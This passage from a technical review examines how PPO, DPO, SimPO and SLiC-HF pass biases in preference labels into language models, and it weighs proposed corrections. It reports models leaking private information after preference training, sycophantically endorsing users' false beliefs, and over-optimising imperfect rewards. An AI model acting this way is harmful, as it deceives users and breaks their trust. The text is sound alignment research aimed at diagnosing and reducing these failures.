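PPO and DPO shifted each of the five measures in broadly the same direction. But supervised fine-tuning had already caused most of the change in stereotypes and accuracy, so the similar final scores partly reflect the shared starting point. Privacy is a better test of the preference stage because leaks increased mainly during PPO and DPO. In 1,800 conversations, a user told the model something private, stressed that it must stay private, and then asked for it. Li and colleagues suggest that leaks increased because pairs labelled for helpfulness had rewarded compliance.

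The toxicity result is also consistent with the preference labels. Of the preferred answers, 5.7 per cent were highly toxic, compared with 8.6 per cent of the rejected ones. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers slightly raised toxicity because some of them were toxic. PPO and DPO, which learn from the difference between preferred and rejected answers, lowered it again.

Two of the measures may partly reflect how often the model says "yes". The stereotype score is the share of biased statements the model says "yes" to when asked if it agrees. In the ethics test, the model reads about a wrong action and is asked whether it is against human morality, so "yes" is always correct. A model that learned to say "yes" more often would therefore look both more prejudiced and more ethical. Li and colleagues themselves attribute the rise in stereotyping to sycophancy. PPO and DPO had similar effects,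 but the study did not vary the labels, so it cannot show which labels caused them.

Controlled experiments support this. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) report in *Alignment Tampering* that a trait correlated with quality rose from 19 per cent of answers to nearly all of them under both PPO and DPO. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested DPO with biases planted in the labels and with the biases of real annotators. In the planted case, the reference model signed its answers with names from different groups equally often, so any imbalance in the trained policy came from the preference stage. DPO learned the annotators' bias in every setting and with every model tested.

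### What happens when researchers reverse the labels

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compared PPO, DPO and SimPO on political and moral questions. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that an answer supported the position in question, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o 92 per cent of the time.

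They first trained on UltraFeedback, an ordinary preference dataset. The table gives the change in each stance during preference training, in percentage points.

| Topic and method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, PPO | +11 | −10 | 0 |
| Immigration, DPO | +2 | −12 | +10 |
| Immigration, SimPO | +18 | −17 | −1 |
| Climate change, PPO | +20 | −18 | −1 |
| Climate change, DPO | +1 | −10 | +10 |
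| Climate change, SimPO | +27 | −24 | −3 |

PPO, SimPO and DPO all made the models less neutral, but PPO and SimPO moved them towards support while DPO moved them mainly towards opposition. Bhatia and colleagues consider these shifts small. They also found that the preferred and rejected answers in the data usually took similar stances and differed more in style. The labels therefore carried little information about which stance to prefer, and the shifts are probably side effects of other things the models learned under each method. When the labels barely favour a trait, even the direction of change can depend on the algorithm.

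The researchers then built a dataset in which the labels did favour a stance. For 9,453 prompts, they had a language model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version, the supporting answer was always labelled as preferred, and in the other, the opposing answer was. Because only the labels differed, comparing the two versions is close to an ideal test of whether a method inherits bias from its labels.

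On immigration, results for a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model differed greatly by method. When the preferred answers were supportive, DPO raised the probability of support by 53 percentage points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the preferred answers were opposed, PPO lowered support by only 2 points. DPO moved the model towards opposition, but opposition did not become its main stance.

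DPO responds unevenly because the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of a favoured trait, so labels of the same strength can make a common stance dominant but leave a rare one in the minority. For example, multiplying the odds by ten raises a stance from 40 to 87 per cent of answers, but raises one that starts at 5 per cent to only about 34 per cent.

PPO's stability is harder to explain. Bhatia and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, and they found that PPO moved further when β was smaller. But the DPO loss is derived from the same penalised objective, so the penalty alone cannot explain a gap of 53 points. The PPO runs may have stopped further from their optimum than the DPO runs did. The researchers also report that larger values of β allowed more change in DPO, which is the opposite of what theory predicts at the optimum and suggests that the DPO runs had not converged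 either.

The researchers suggest that SimPO's updates fade once the winning response leads by the required margin. But changing that margin made little difference, so the explanation is uncertain. The experiment clearly shows that the same labels produced shifts of different sizes at the settings the researchers chose. Determining whether one method is inherently more responsive to a bias would require comparing the methods at equal distances from the reference model.

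### Fresh answers and fixed pairs

PPO trains on answers that the policy writes during training (on-policy data), while DPO and direct SLiC-HF usually train on a fixed set of answers, often written by other models (off-policy data). This affects which biased answers training can reinforce. Suppose labellers like reassuring phrases, but no answer in the dataset ends with a compliment to the user. If the policy writes such an ending during PPO, the reward model may score it highly, and the next update will make it more common. DPO on the fixed pairs can make that ending more common only by generalising from other reassuring phrases.

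Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) similarly argue, in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, that DPO has no direct signal to raise the probability of a good answer that appears in no pair. Under their theorem, the probability of any answer missing from the pairs does not change at all. That cannot hold exactly in a language model, because its answers share parameters and their probabilities must add up to one, but the missing signal is still a limitation.

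They also derive DPO's best policy from the sources of the answers. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of preferred answers, $\pi_l$ is that of rejected answers, and the two are independent for a given prompt, then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

When β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, this reduces to $\pi_w$, so the policy has the same distribution as the preferred answers. If a confident tone appears in 20 per cent of the reference model's answers and 60 per cent of the preferred ones, the best policy uses it 60 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5, it does so 90 per cent of the time, assuming the answers are otherwise alike. Pan and colleagues add that DPO and RLHF may reach different policies when the Bradley-Terry model does not hold, although a reward model fitted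 to these pairs would learn the same ratio.

Training on newly generated answers does not always strengthen a bias. In the formatting experiments, PPO and iterative DPO increased the use of bold type far more than offline DPO did, and in repeated rounds of DPO a judge kept rewarding features that the policy had learned to produce. In both cases a biased judge scored the new answers. Pan and colleagues analyse a different arrangement, in which the preferred answers stay fixed and the current policy writes only the rejected ones. They show that this amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. As the policy's answers come to resemble the preferred ones, the differences within each pair disappear, and so does the pressure to exaggerate them.

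Fixed preference pairs can differ from what the model would write. Pan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this mismatch harmed DPO more than PPO. They also cite evidence that relying too heavily on the model's own outputs (on-policy data) can make DPO training unstable.

### Errors in explicit and implicit rewards

A separate reward model adds its own errors to those in the labels, and optimising an imperfect reward too hard can lower true quality, a problem known as over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model as a stand-in for people, had it label pairs of answers, and trained a second reward model on those labels. They then optimised answers against the second model and checked them with the first. The relationship between the two scores followed a different curve under reinforcement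 learning than under best-of-N selection, and the size of the reward model affected both curves in a regular way.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO still suffers from overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC that measures probabilities relative to the reference model. They tried seven values of β for each method, and GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

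Under all three methods, quality rose as the policy moved away from the reference model and then fell. Runs with a weak constraint often peaked after only a quarter of the data. The win rates fitted a curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}]}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The term $a\,d$ represents the early gains, while the logarithmic term describes how moving further from the reference model becomes less useful and eventually harmful. DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO stayed closer to the reference model at the same β and was less prone to over-optimisation. The largest model trained with IPO showed almost no over-optimisation.

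IPO's advantage may not carry over to other data. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) compared several losses under identical conditions and measured how accurately the models answered questions. At their best points in training, DPO scored 56.0, IPO 55.7 and KTO 56.1. By the end, DPO and KTO had each lost less than two points, but IPO had fallen to 46.0. These results show how much a comparison between losses can depend on when training stops, although they do not measure bias.

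Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in implicit reward length explained on the policies' own answers. It explained more in small models than in large ones, and more when a strong KL penalty kept the policy close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited room to change relies on the simplest features in the data. If so, a stronger KL penalty reduces the total change but may make length a larger part of what the model learns. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the reference model but did not prevent over-optimisation.

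Over-optimisation is possible without a separate reward model because the preference pairs leave much of the policy undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, and two labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two answers equal probability. It is the same whether they have half the probability each or almost none, with nearly all of it on the third answer, which nobody has compared with anything. In a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

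In RLHF, a reward model would also have to estimate a score for the third answer, and the estimate might be poor. But given that score, the KL-penalised objective determines how probable the answer should be. A developer can also inspect the reward model's scores before training the policy, whereas under DPO the errors are already part of the policy.

DPO can also go wrong when the policy cannot represent what the labels imply. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has only one adjustable parameter, which makes the first answer more probable and the second less probable, or the reverse. Starting from equal probabilities, the average reward is 1. The outcome then depends on how often the dataset compares each pair:

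| Comparisons | First answer (reward 1) | Second answer (reward 2) | Third answer (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of each pair | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| 50 of first and third, 5 of each other pair | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.895 |

In the unbalanced dataset, most labels favour the first answer over the third, so DPO makes the first more probable. This policy can only do that by making the second answer, the best of the three, less probable. IPO made the same mistake. Training the same policy with a reward model that had learned the true rewards would make the second answer more probable, because that raises the average reward. The example shows that the equivalence between DPO and RLHF can fail even with accurate labels if the policy is too limited. Large language models are far more flexible, so for them it shows only that the mistake is possible.

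### Pairs that training leaves in the wrong order

A trained policy can also fail to match the labels it was trained on. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the preferred answer in a pair at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Four well-known models, two trained with DPO and two with RLHF, scored below 60 per cent on most common preference datasets.

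On one dataset, the four models ranked only 40 to 42 per cent of pairs correctly. Some of the failures occurred because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, and preferred answers are often longer. Even after adjusting for length, Chen and colleagues found that the models ranked only 53 or 54 per cent correctly. They calculated that perfect training on accurate preference rates would usually have produced figures above 90 per cent.

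Researchers trained three models on Anthropic's dialogue pairs with DPO and tracked individual pairs during training. In the run they describe in most detail, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the initially wrong rankings by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. Most of the improvement came from widening the gap between responses in pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

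DPO can lower its loss on a pair of answers without changing which one the policy ranks higher. Let $c$ be the log ratio of the rejected answer's probability to the preferred answer's under the reference model. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly only if its loss on that pair falls to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$ or below. Every pair starts with a loss of about 0.69. If $c$ is 50, which is quite possible for long answers, and β is 0.1, the loss has to fall below 0.007 before the order changes.

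A label can affect the policy even when the policy still ranks the pair wrongly, because training can narrow the gap between the two responses. If many such pairs favour the same trait, the policy can shift noticeably towards that trait while its ranking accuracy barely changes. Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor measure of inherited bias. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but that win rate later fell while ranking accuracy kept improving.

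Fitting the training pairs does not guarantee the intended behaviour on new prompts either. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used DPO to try to stop a model from endorsing users' actions too readily. The preferred answer in each pair agreed with a human response on whether to endorse the action. DPO optimised its loss as intended, but on one of two datasets it did not bring the endorsement rate to the human level. The paper's own method did better with the same training set, but it also used a different training signal, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

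### A bias that needs no biased label

The algorithm can also distort preferences that the labels record correctly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that KL-regularised training can shrink the share of answers that a minority prefers, even with a perfect reward model. The paper's example is a request to suggest a drink, with coffee and tea as the possible answers.

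Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer coffee and 40 per cent prefer tea. As in the earlier example of a trait that wins 60 per cent of comparisons, coffee's reward leads by 0.405, so the odds of coffee under the best policy are

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{coffee})}{\pi^*(\text{tea})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{coffee})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{tea})} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table gives the share of coffee suggestions after training, for three reference models that start with different habits.

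| β | Reference suggests coffee 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 60.0% | 93.1% |
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| 0.1 | 86.5% | 98.3% | 99.8% |

In this table, the policy matches people's preferences only when β is 1 and the reference model suggests coffee 50 per cent of the time. A reference model that suggests coffee 10 per cent of the time would also lead to a match at a β of about 0.16, but no single β works for every starting point. At β = 0.1, the model that starts at 50 per cent suggests tea less than 2 per cent of the time after training, although 40 per cent of people prefer it. If the reference model suggests coffee 90 per cent of the time, no value of β can bring that down to 60 per cent, because training always raises the share of the more popular answer.

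Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority's answer almost disappears. They attribute it mainly to the reference model, whose biases pass into the policy through the KL penalty. Stopping training early reduces the distortion but leaves the optimum unchanged. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with other common measures of distance does not remove the distortion. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so it has the same problem.

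Whether this counts as a bias depends on what the developer wants. When someone asks for one drink suggestion, the most popular drink may be the best answer every time. But on a moral question that splits the public 60 to 40, a model that gives the majority view in 98 per cent of its answers would misrepresent public opinion.

To look for collapse in practice, they sampled two answers to each of many prompts and compared their probabilities under the reference model. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length partly explain this. However, a model can express the same opinion in many ways, so a huge gap between two specific answers does not prove that one of the opinions has vanished.

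Their proposed fix, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The average of $-\log \pi$ is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. Coffee and tea then have weights of 1.5 and 1, so their probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent, regardless of what the reference model assigns them.

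Without a reference model, though, nothing stops the policy from producing nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues tried this on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, rose above 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. They therefore applied the entropy term only to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

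They tested this version with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and measured the average KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's over pairs of sampled answers. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller model, reductions of about 29 and 41 per cent. Zero would mean a perfect match, so a good deal of mismatch remained.

Preference matching cannot distinguish a legitimate minority view from a mistake. If labellers choose a padded answer over an equally good concise one 60 per cent of the time, the policy is trained to write the padded one 60 per cent of the time. This is less than the 98 per cent that standard training would give at β = 0.1 if the starting model were equally likely to write either answer, but it still reproduces the labellers' error.

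### What survives of "regardless of training algorithm"

The choice of algorithm affects how much bias a model inherits more than the direction of that bias. When labels clearly favour a trait, nothing built into these methods counteracts it, and in most of the experiments every method moved the model towards the labels. The size of the shift varied, however. The reversed labels shifted models trained with DPO strongly, those trained with SimPO moderately and those trained with PPO hardly at all, so a model may inherit almost nothing from a strong bias in its labels. A model that stays that close to its starting point will probably also learn little of what the developer wanted from the labels.

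It is still unclear how much of the difference comes from the loss functions. A developer who switches from PPO to DPO usually also changes the source of the answers, the effective strength of the KL penalty and how far the policy moves from the reference model. None of these studies planted one bias and compared PPO, DPO and SLiC at equal distances from that model. Some methods let the developer choose how strictly to follow the labels. In the constrained version of DPO by Yang and colleagues, lowering one parameter enforces the constraint less strictly, and setting it to zero gives ordinary DPO.

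## What it takes to remove a bias that the labels contain

The argument's fourth premise is that changing the loss function cannot separate bias from quality without information from outside the labels. Several published corrections do improve models trained on biased labels, but each relies on something the preference pairs don't contain, such as an assumed error rate, a detector for one trait or a set of more carefully made labels.

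### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose a company is training a tutoring assistant and wants students to learn as much as possible. When two answers are equally accurate, labellers choose the more encouraging one 60 per cent of the time. Encouragement may help students learn by keeping them working, or it may make no difference and labellers only think it does. The company wants the model to learn the preference only if encouragement helps students learn.

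Suppose that labellers would choose each response with the same probability in both worlds, for every pair the company could show them. A training method turns its inputs (the labelled pairs, the reference model and settings such as β) into a policy. The inputs follow the same distribution in both worlds, so the resulting policy does too. PPO, DPO and SLiC-HF may produce different policies, but none of those policies can depend on whether encouragement works. Collecting more labels of the same kind or changing the loss function doesn't help.

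If 20 per cent of the reference model's answers are encouraging and β is 0.1, the best policy is encouraging 93.5 per cent of the time if the labellers are right and 20 per cent of the time if the tone has no value. These targets are 73.5 percentage points apart, so any method that receives only the labels must miss the correct one by at least 36.75 points in one of the two cases.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states the general point that no amount of preference data can distinguish two reward functions that produce exactly the same preferences. This ambiguity is harmless when both functions lead to the same behaviour, as when they differ only by a constant, but the two in the tutoring example lead to very different behaviour.

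*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of human choice identifiable if unlimited data from it would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. If labellers' choices followed the Bradley-Terry model with the developer's true reward, the win rates between responses would reveal every difference in reward. But if labellers may also give a mistaken bonus $b$ to responses with some trait, the win rates reveal only differences in the sum of the true reward and the bonus.

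A similar problem arises when researchers infer what people want from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that nobody can infer a person's reward function from behaviour without assumptions about how the person plans. According to a result quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. In the tutoring case, doing so could make matters worse, because "labellers value encouragement" is simpler than "labellers value learning and overrate encouragement".

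The argument applies only if the labels would be the same in both worlds. If the labels for some pairs would differ, the developer can collect them. A pre-trained model may also have been trained on a good deal of text about how students learn, but the developer still has to decide when to trust that knowledge over the labels. A correction can also be right by luck. The length penalty for DPO shortens answers whether people overrate length or value it correctly, so it helps only if the developer is right that people overrate it.

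### Losses that assume random flips

Several variants of DPO assume that a known share of labels flipped at random. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) describes one called conservative DPO. If $g$ is the gap between the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser, and ε is the assumed flip rate, the loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-g)$$

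Conservative DPO counts each label partly as a preference for the other answer, which weakens the preference the policy learns but doesn't recover the true one. In the earlier example, flipping 20 per cent of labels turned a 70 per cent preference into 62 per cent. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.2 would fit a share of about 57 per cent, even further from the true 70 per cent.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a loss that removes the effect of random flips on average. In their tests on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data, it coped better with noisy labels than ordinary DPO did. Wang and colleagues object that it needs a precise estimate of the flip rate, which developers seldom have. Their own loss for a labelled pair is

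$$-\log\frac{e^{g}+a}{e^{g}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

where η is the assumed flip rate. For RLHF, $g$ is the gap between the reward model's scores, and for DPO it is the gap between implicit rewards. With no flips, $a$ is zero and the formula becomes the usual logistic loss. With enough labels, minimising it undoes the flips:

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - \eta}{1 - 2\eta}$$

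The table applies this correction, with η set to 20 per cent, to the earlier examples of random flips and one-way errors, and to a third case in which two answers are equally good but labellers favour the confident one.

| Case | True share | Observed share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, share for the better answer | 70% | 62% | 70% |
| One-way errors, share for the short answer | 70% | 49% | 48% |
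| Bias towards confidence, share for the confident answer | 50% | 60% | 67% |

The correction works perfectly on random flips but makes both kinds of bias worse. It always moves a share away from 50 per cent, so it can't reverse a majority that is wrong. In the third case, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that uses a confident tone in 20 per cent of its answers, the best policy would use a confident tone in 99.6 per cent of answers with the correction and 93.5 per cent without it.

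The gradient has a similar effect during training. Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks against the label. The loss proposed by Wang and colleagues gives such pairs less weight as the disagreement grows, because they are likely to be mislabelled. But if length decides most of the labels, these may be the pairs in which a labeller correctly rejected a padded response.

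Because the true flip rate is unknown, Wang and colleagues tune $a$ by hand. They prove that overestimating the rate is safe, but the proof relies on the assumption that one answer in every pair is certainly preferable. If people sincerely split 60 to 40 and the developer assumes that 40 per cent of labels flipped, the formula raises the majority's share to 100 per cent and erases the minority's preference.

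*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate depend on the content of each pair, which sounds closer to a correction for bias. But it assumes that people's underlying decisions follow the Bradley-Terry model and that most errors come from outside, for example from distraction or tampering. If flip rates can take any value and 60 per cent of labels favour one response, the true share could be 70 per cent with a quarter of labels flipped, or 30 per cent with three quarters flipped. The labels alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the correction depends on the assumptions about flips.

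These losses take little compute to run and have versions for both reward models and DPO. Direct SLiC-HF needs them less, because its unregularised hinge loss follows the majority preference, and random flips at a rate below one half don't change that preference. A developer using sample-and-rank could train the judge with a corrected loss. These losses don't protect any of the three methods from a bias that consistently favours one kind of response.

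### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues designed a correction for one particular bias. They look for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum, as measured by KL divergence, among those that endorse false beliefs no more often than the reference model does. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that a developer can reach it by changing the reward on prompts in which the user holds a false belief:

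$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda(x) = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

$A$ is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average exponential weights of endorsing and correcting answers, as in the amplification theorem. If biased labels add a fixed bonus of 0.405 to agreement and answers are otherwise equal, λ is also 0.405 and cancels the bonus. If training would not have increased agreement, λ is zero and nothing changes.

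The formula requires two facts that preference pairs don't record: whether an answer agrees with the user, and whether the user is wrong. If the penalty didn't depend on whether the user is wrong, it would also discourage agreement with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model judge, a small trained classifier or a probe of the model's internal activations to detect agreement. They warn that any detector will make mistakes, because users often imply a view without stating it, and that a policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit those mistakes.

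The penalty also has a modest target. In the earlier example of a trait that makes answers worse, unbiased labels would have reduced the trait's share from 20 to about 3 per cent. If that trait is agreement, the penalty only holds its share at 20 per cent, so it stops the labels from making sycophancy worse but doesn't achieve the reduction that unbiased labels would have brought.

Computing a separate λ for each prompt takes a lot of computation and may not generalise to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also propose using one value for all of them. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The experiment supports the idea of penalising agreement, but it doesn't test whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder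 one.

The penalty is easiest to apply in RLHF, where the developer can subtract it from the reward. For DPO, the algebra behind the length penalty shows that the equivalent is to add $\lambda\,(A(x,y_w) - A(x,y_l))$ to the gap inside the logistic function. The developer would have to choose $\lambda$ by trial and error, because $m_1$ and $m_0$ depend on rewards that DPO doesn't compute in advance. The same term could shift the margin in SLiC's hinge loss, though Shapira and colleagues derive neither the DPO nor the SLiC version.

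### Preserving named features

Preference feature preservation is Kim and colleagues' remedy for bias that grows over rounds of training. It uses predefined features in five domains: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Each domain has five values, such as clarity or conciseness for style. Classifiers trained on GPT-4o's analysis of the original preference pairs assign these values to new prompts, and the method then adjusts the assignments so that the overall proportion of each value matches that in the original pairs.

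The experiments ran for four rounds on a seven-billion-parameter model, starting from 10,000 labelled pairs. The method builds on SPA, a procedure that uses the model's own implicit reward to label new pairs. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2 and include its adjustment for length.

| Training | Average length in characters | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 901 | 7.6% |
| SPA | 2,412 | 14.2% |
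| Iterative DPO | 1,709 | 13.1% |
| Iterative DPO with a length penalty in its loss | 1,613 | 13.1% |
| Feature preservation | 1,187 | 15.2% |
| Feature preservation with randomly assigned features | 1,211 | 11.6% |

SPA is the fairest comparison, because iterative DPO used a β ten times smaller. Feature preservation halved the length of SPA's answers, but answers were almost as short with random features. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from giving the model explicit instructions about features rather than from preserving their proportions. The proportions appear to matter for the win rate, though.

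This method aims to keep the original preferences, so it retains any bias they had. The original pairs came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, so the preferences it kept were GPT-4's rather than people's. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a predefined list of features can't remove every bias. The method also requires repeated calls to a strong language model. It could in principle work with PPO or with repeated rounds of sample-and-rank, since both generate new answers, but Kim and colleagues tested only DPO-style training. Single-pass DPO and direct SLiC-HF generate no new answers, so they don't have the feedback loop that this method addresses.

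### Asking different people or different questions

The tutoring company could settle its question by testing students a week after their lessons. If testing is impractical, it could show labellers evidence about encouragement and ask them which answer would teach a student more. Labellers with a mistaken belief might then change their choices, while those with a well-founded one would not. Better annotation removes bias by producing different labels for situations that the earlier labels did not distinguish.

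Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend representative pools of annotators and deliberately varied examples, because the datasets they studied differed in how much they rewarded unwarranted agreement. But those datasets also differed in their prompts and answers, so the comparison can't show how much a new pool or new instructions would affect this bias. A broader pool would help most when the bias comes from leaving people out, and less when nearly everyone makes the same error, such as failing to notice that a plausible statement is false.

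Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest auditing a dataset by whether users' claims are true and rebalancing it before training. In the earlier example, labellers preferred agreeing with true claims as strongly as they preferred correcting false ones, and agreement won 58 per cent of comparisons only because most claims were true. If the developer gives true and false claims equal weight, agreement wins half the comparisons, and training no longer pushes a reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones towards agreement. But such a model loses the justified preference for agreeing with users who are right. Rebalancing also requires someone to judge which claims are true, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced data.

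RLHF, DPO and SLiC-HF all learn from labels, so better labels help all three. Improving the labels mainly takes people's time, especially if labellers have to check facts or the subject requires experts.

### Filtering pairs with a reward model

A cheaper option is to discard pairs whose labels look wrong. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a separate reward model to score every answer in five open preference datasets. In four of the datasets, the reward model agreed with the label on only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, which contains only code, possibly because faults such as syntax errors are easier to recognise.

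They then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the five. They kept a pair if its prompt was well written and the reward model gave the preferred answer a fairly high score, above that of the rejected answer. The first version removed too many examples of ordinary instructions, so they added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code and 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning. The final dataset has about 190,000 pairs, 30 per cent fewer than the Tülu 3 preference data, which had been the best of the five.

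Djuhera and colleagues tested eight models with DPO, and UltraMix gave every one its highest average score on 14 benchmarks. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the average rose from 54.0 to 56.0, and the score on questions that invite common misconceptions rose from 56.8 to 63.3. This is good evidence that filtering can improve a dataset, though they found that no single filter was enough. They did not measure length or sycophancy.

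Keeping only the pairs where a reward model agrees with the label can strengthen a bias that the two share. Suppose labellers choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores the longer one higher in 70 per cent of pairs, independently of the label. The label and the score then agree on the longer answer in 42 per cent of pairs and on the shorter one in 12 per cent, so the longer answer is preferred in 78 per cent of the pairs that are kept. Checking the result with another reward model, as Djuhera and colleagues did, gives limited reassurance if both models were trained on similar preferences.

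A developer can avoid this by filtering on a specific trait, as in the Stack experiment that balanced pairs by length before PPO. But the developer has to find the pairs responsible for the bias. In the Olmo 3 experiment, removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy didn't reduce it. Filtering works with any method that trains on pairs, but it leaves less data. Djuhera and colleagues tested it only with DPO.

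### AI judges and their own biases

Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by models, so that policies don't inherit annotators' biases. But a model that judges answers needs instructions, which can introduce their own bias.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with grading rubrics. They started with about 3,600 values that appear in real conversations with AI systems and selected 20 likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness still penalised answers that challenged the user's position, and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each rubric had a counterpart that prioritised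 the opposite value.

They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, giving the judge a different rubric for each copy. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the rubrics that stressed these values agreed inappropriately in 39.88 per cent of test answers, compared with 36.93 per cent for models trained on the opposing rubrics. This difference of 2.95 percentage points had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10. It was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.89 per cent.

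Each pair of runs used the same starting model, prompts and algorithm, so the rubrics caused the difference. The reward used no human labels, so this is a clear case of a policy inheriting bias from AI feedback. But the effect is small, and the researchers chose the values to make it likely. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment covers one small model and one algorithm, so it doesn't show how DPO or SLiC would respond to the same judges.

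A developer can also use a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI labels. Xia and colleagues do this by subtracting an estimate of the judge's error from the DPO loss. If $\ell(z)$ is the loss on a pair with label $z$, the corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell(z_i^{\text{AI}}) - \ell(z_i^{\text{human}})\big]$$

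The sum covers $n$ pairs that have both kinds of label. The weights $w_i$ adjust for any difference between the answers people labelled and those in the larger AI-labelled dataset. Suppose the judge chooses the confident answer in 70 per cent of equal-quality pairs and people choose it in 60 per cent. The correction removes the extra ten percentage points, so DPO's target reward gap falls from 0.847 to 0.405.

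This correction measures the difference between the two sources without assuming its form, so it can handle errors that depend on a trait, which a correction for random flips cannot. It treats the human labels as the truth, so the human labellers' own bias towards confident answers remains. It would remove that bias too if the trusted labels came from experts who had checked the answers and showed no preference for confidence.

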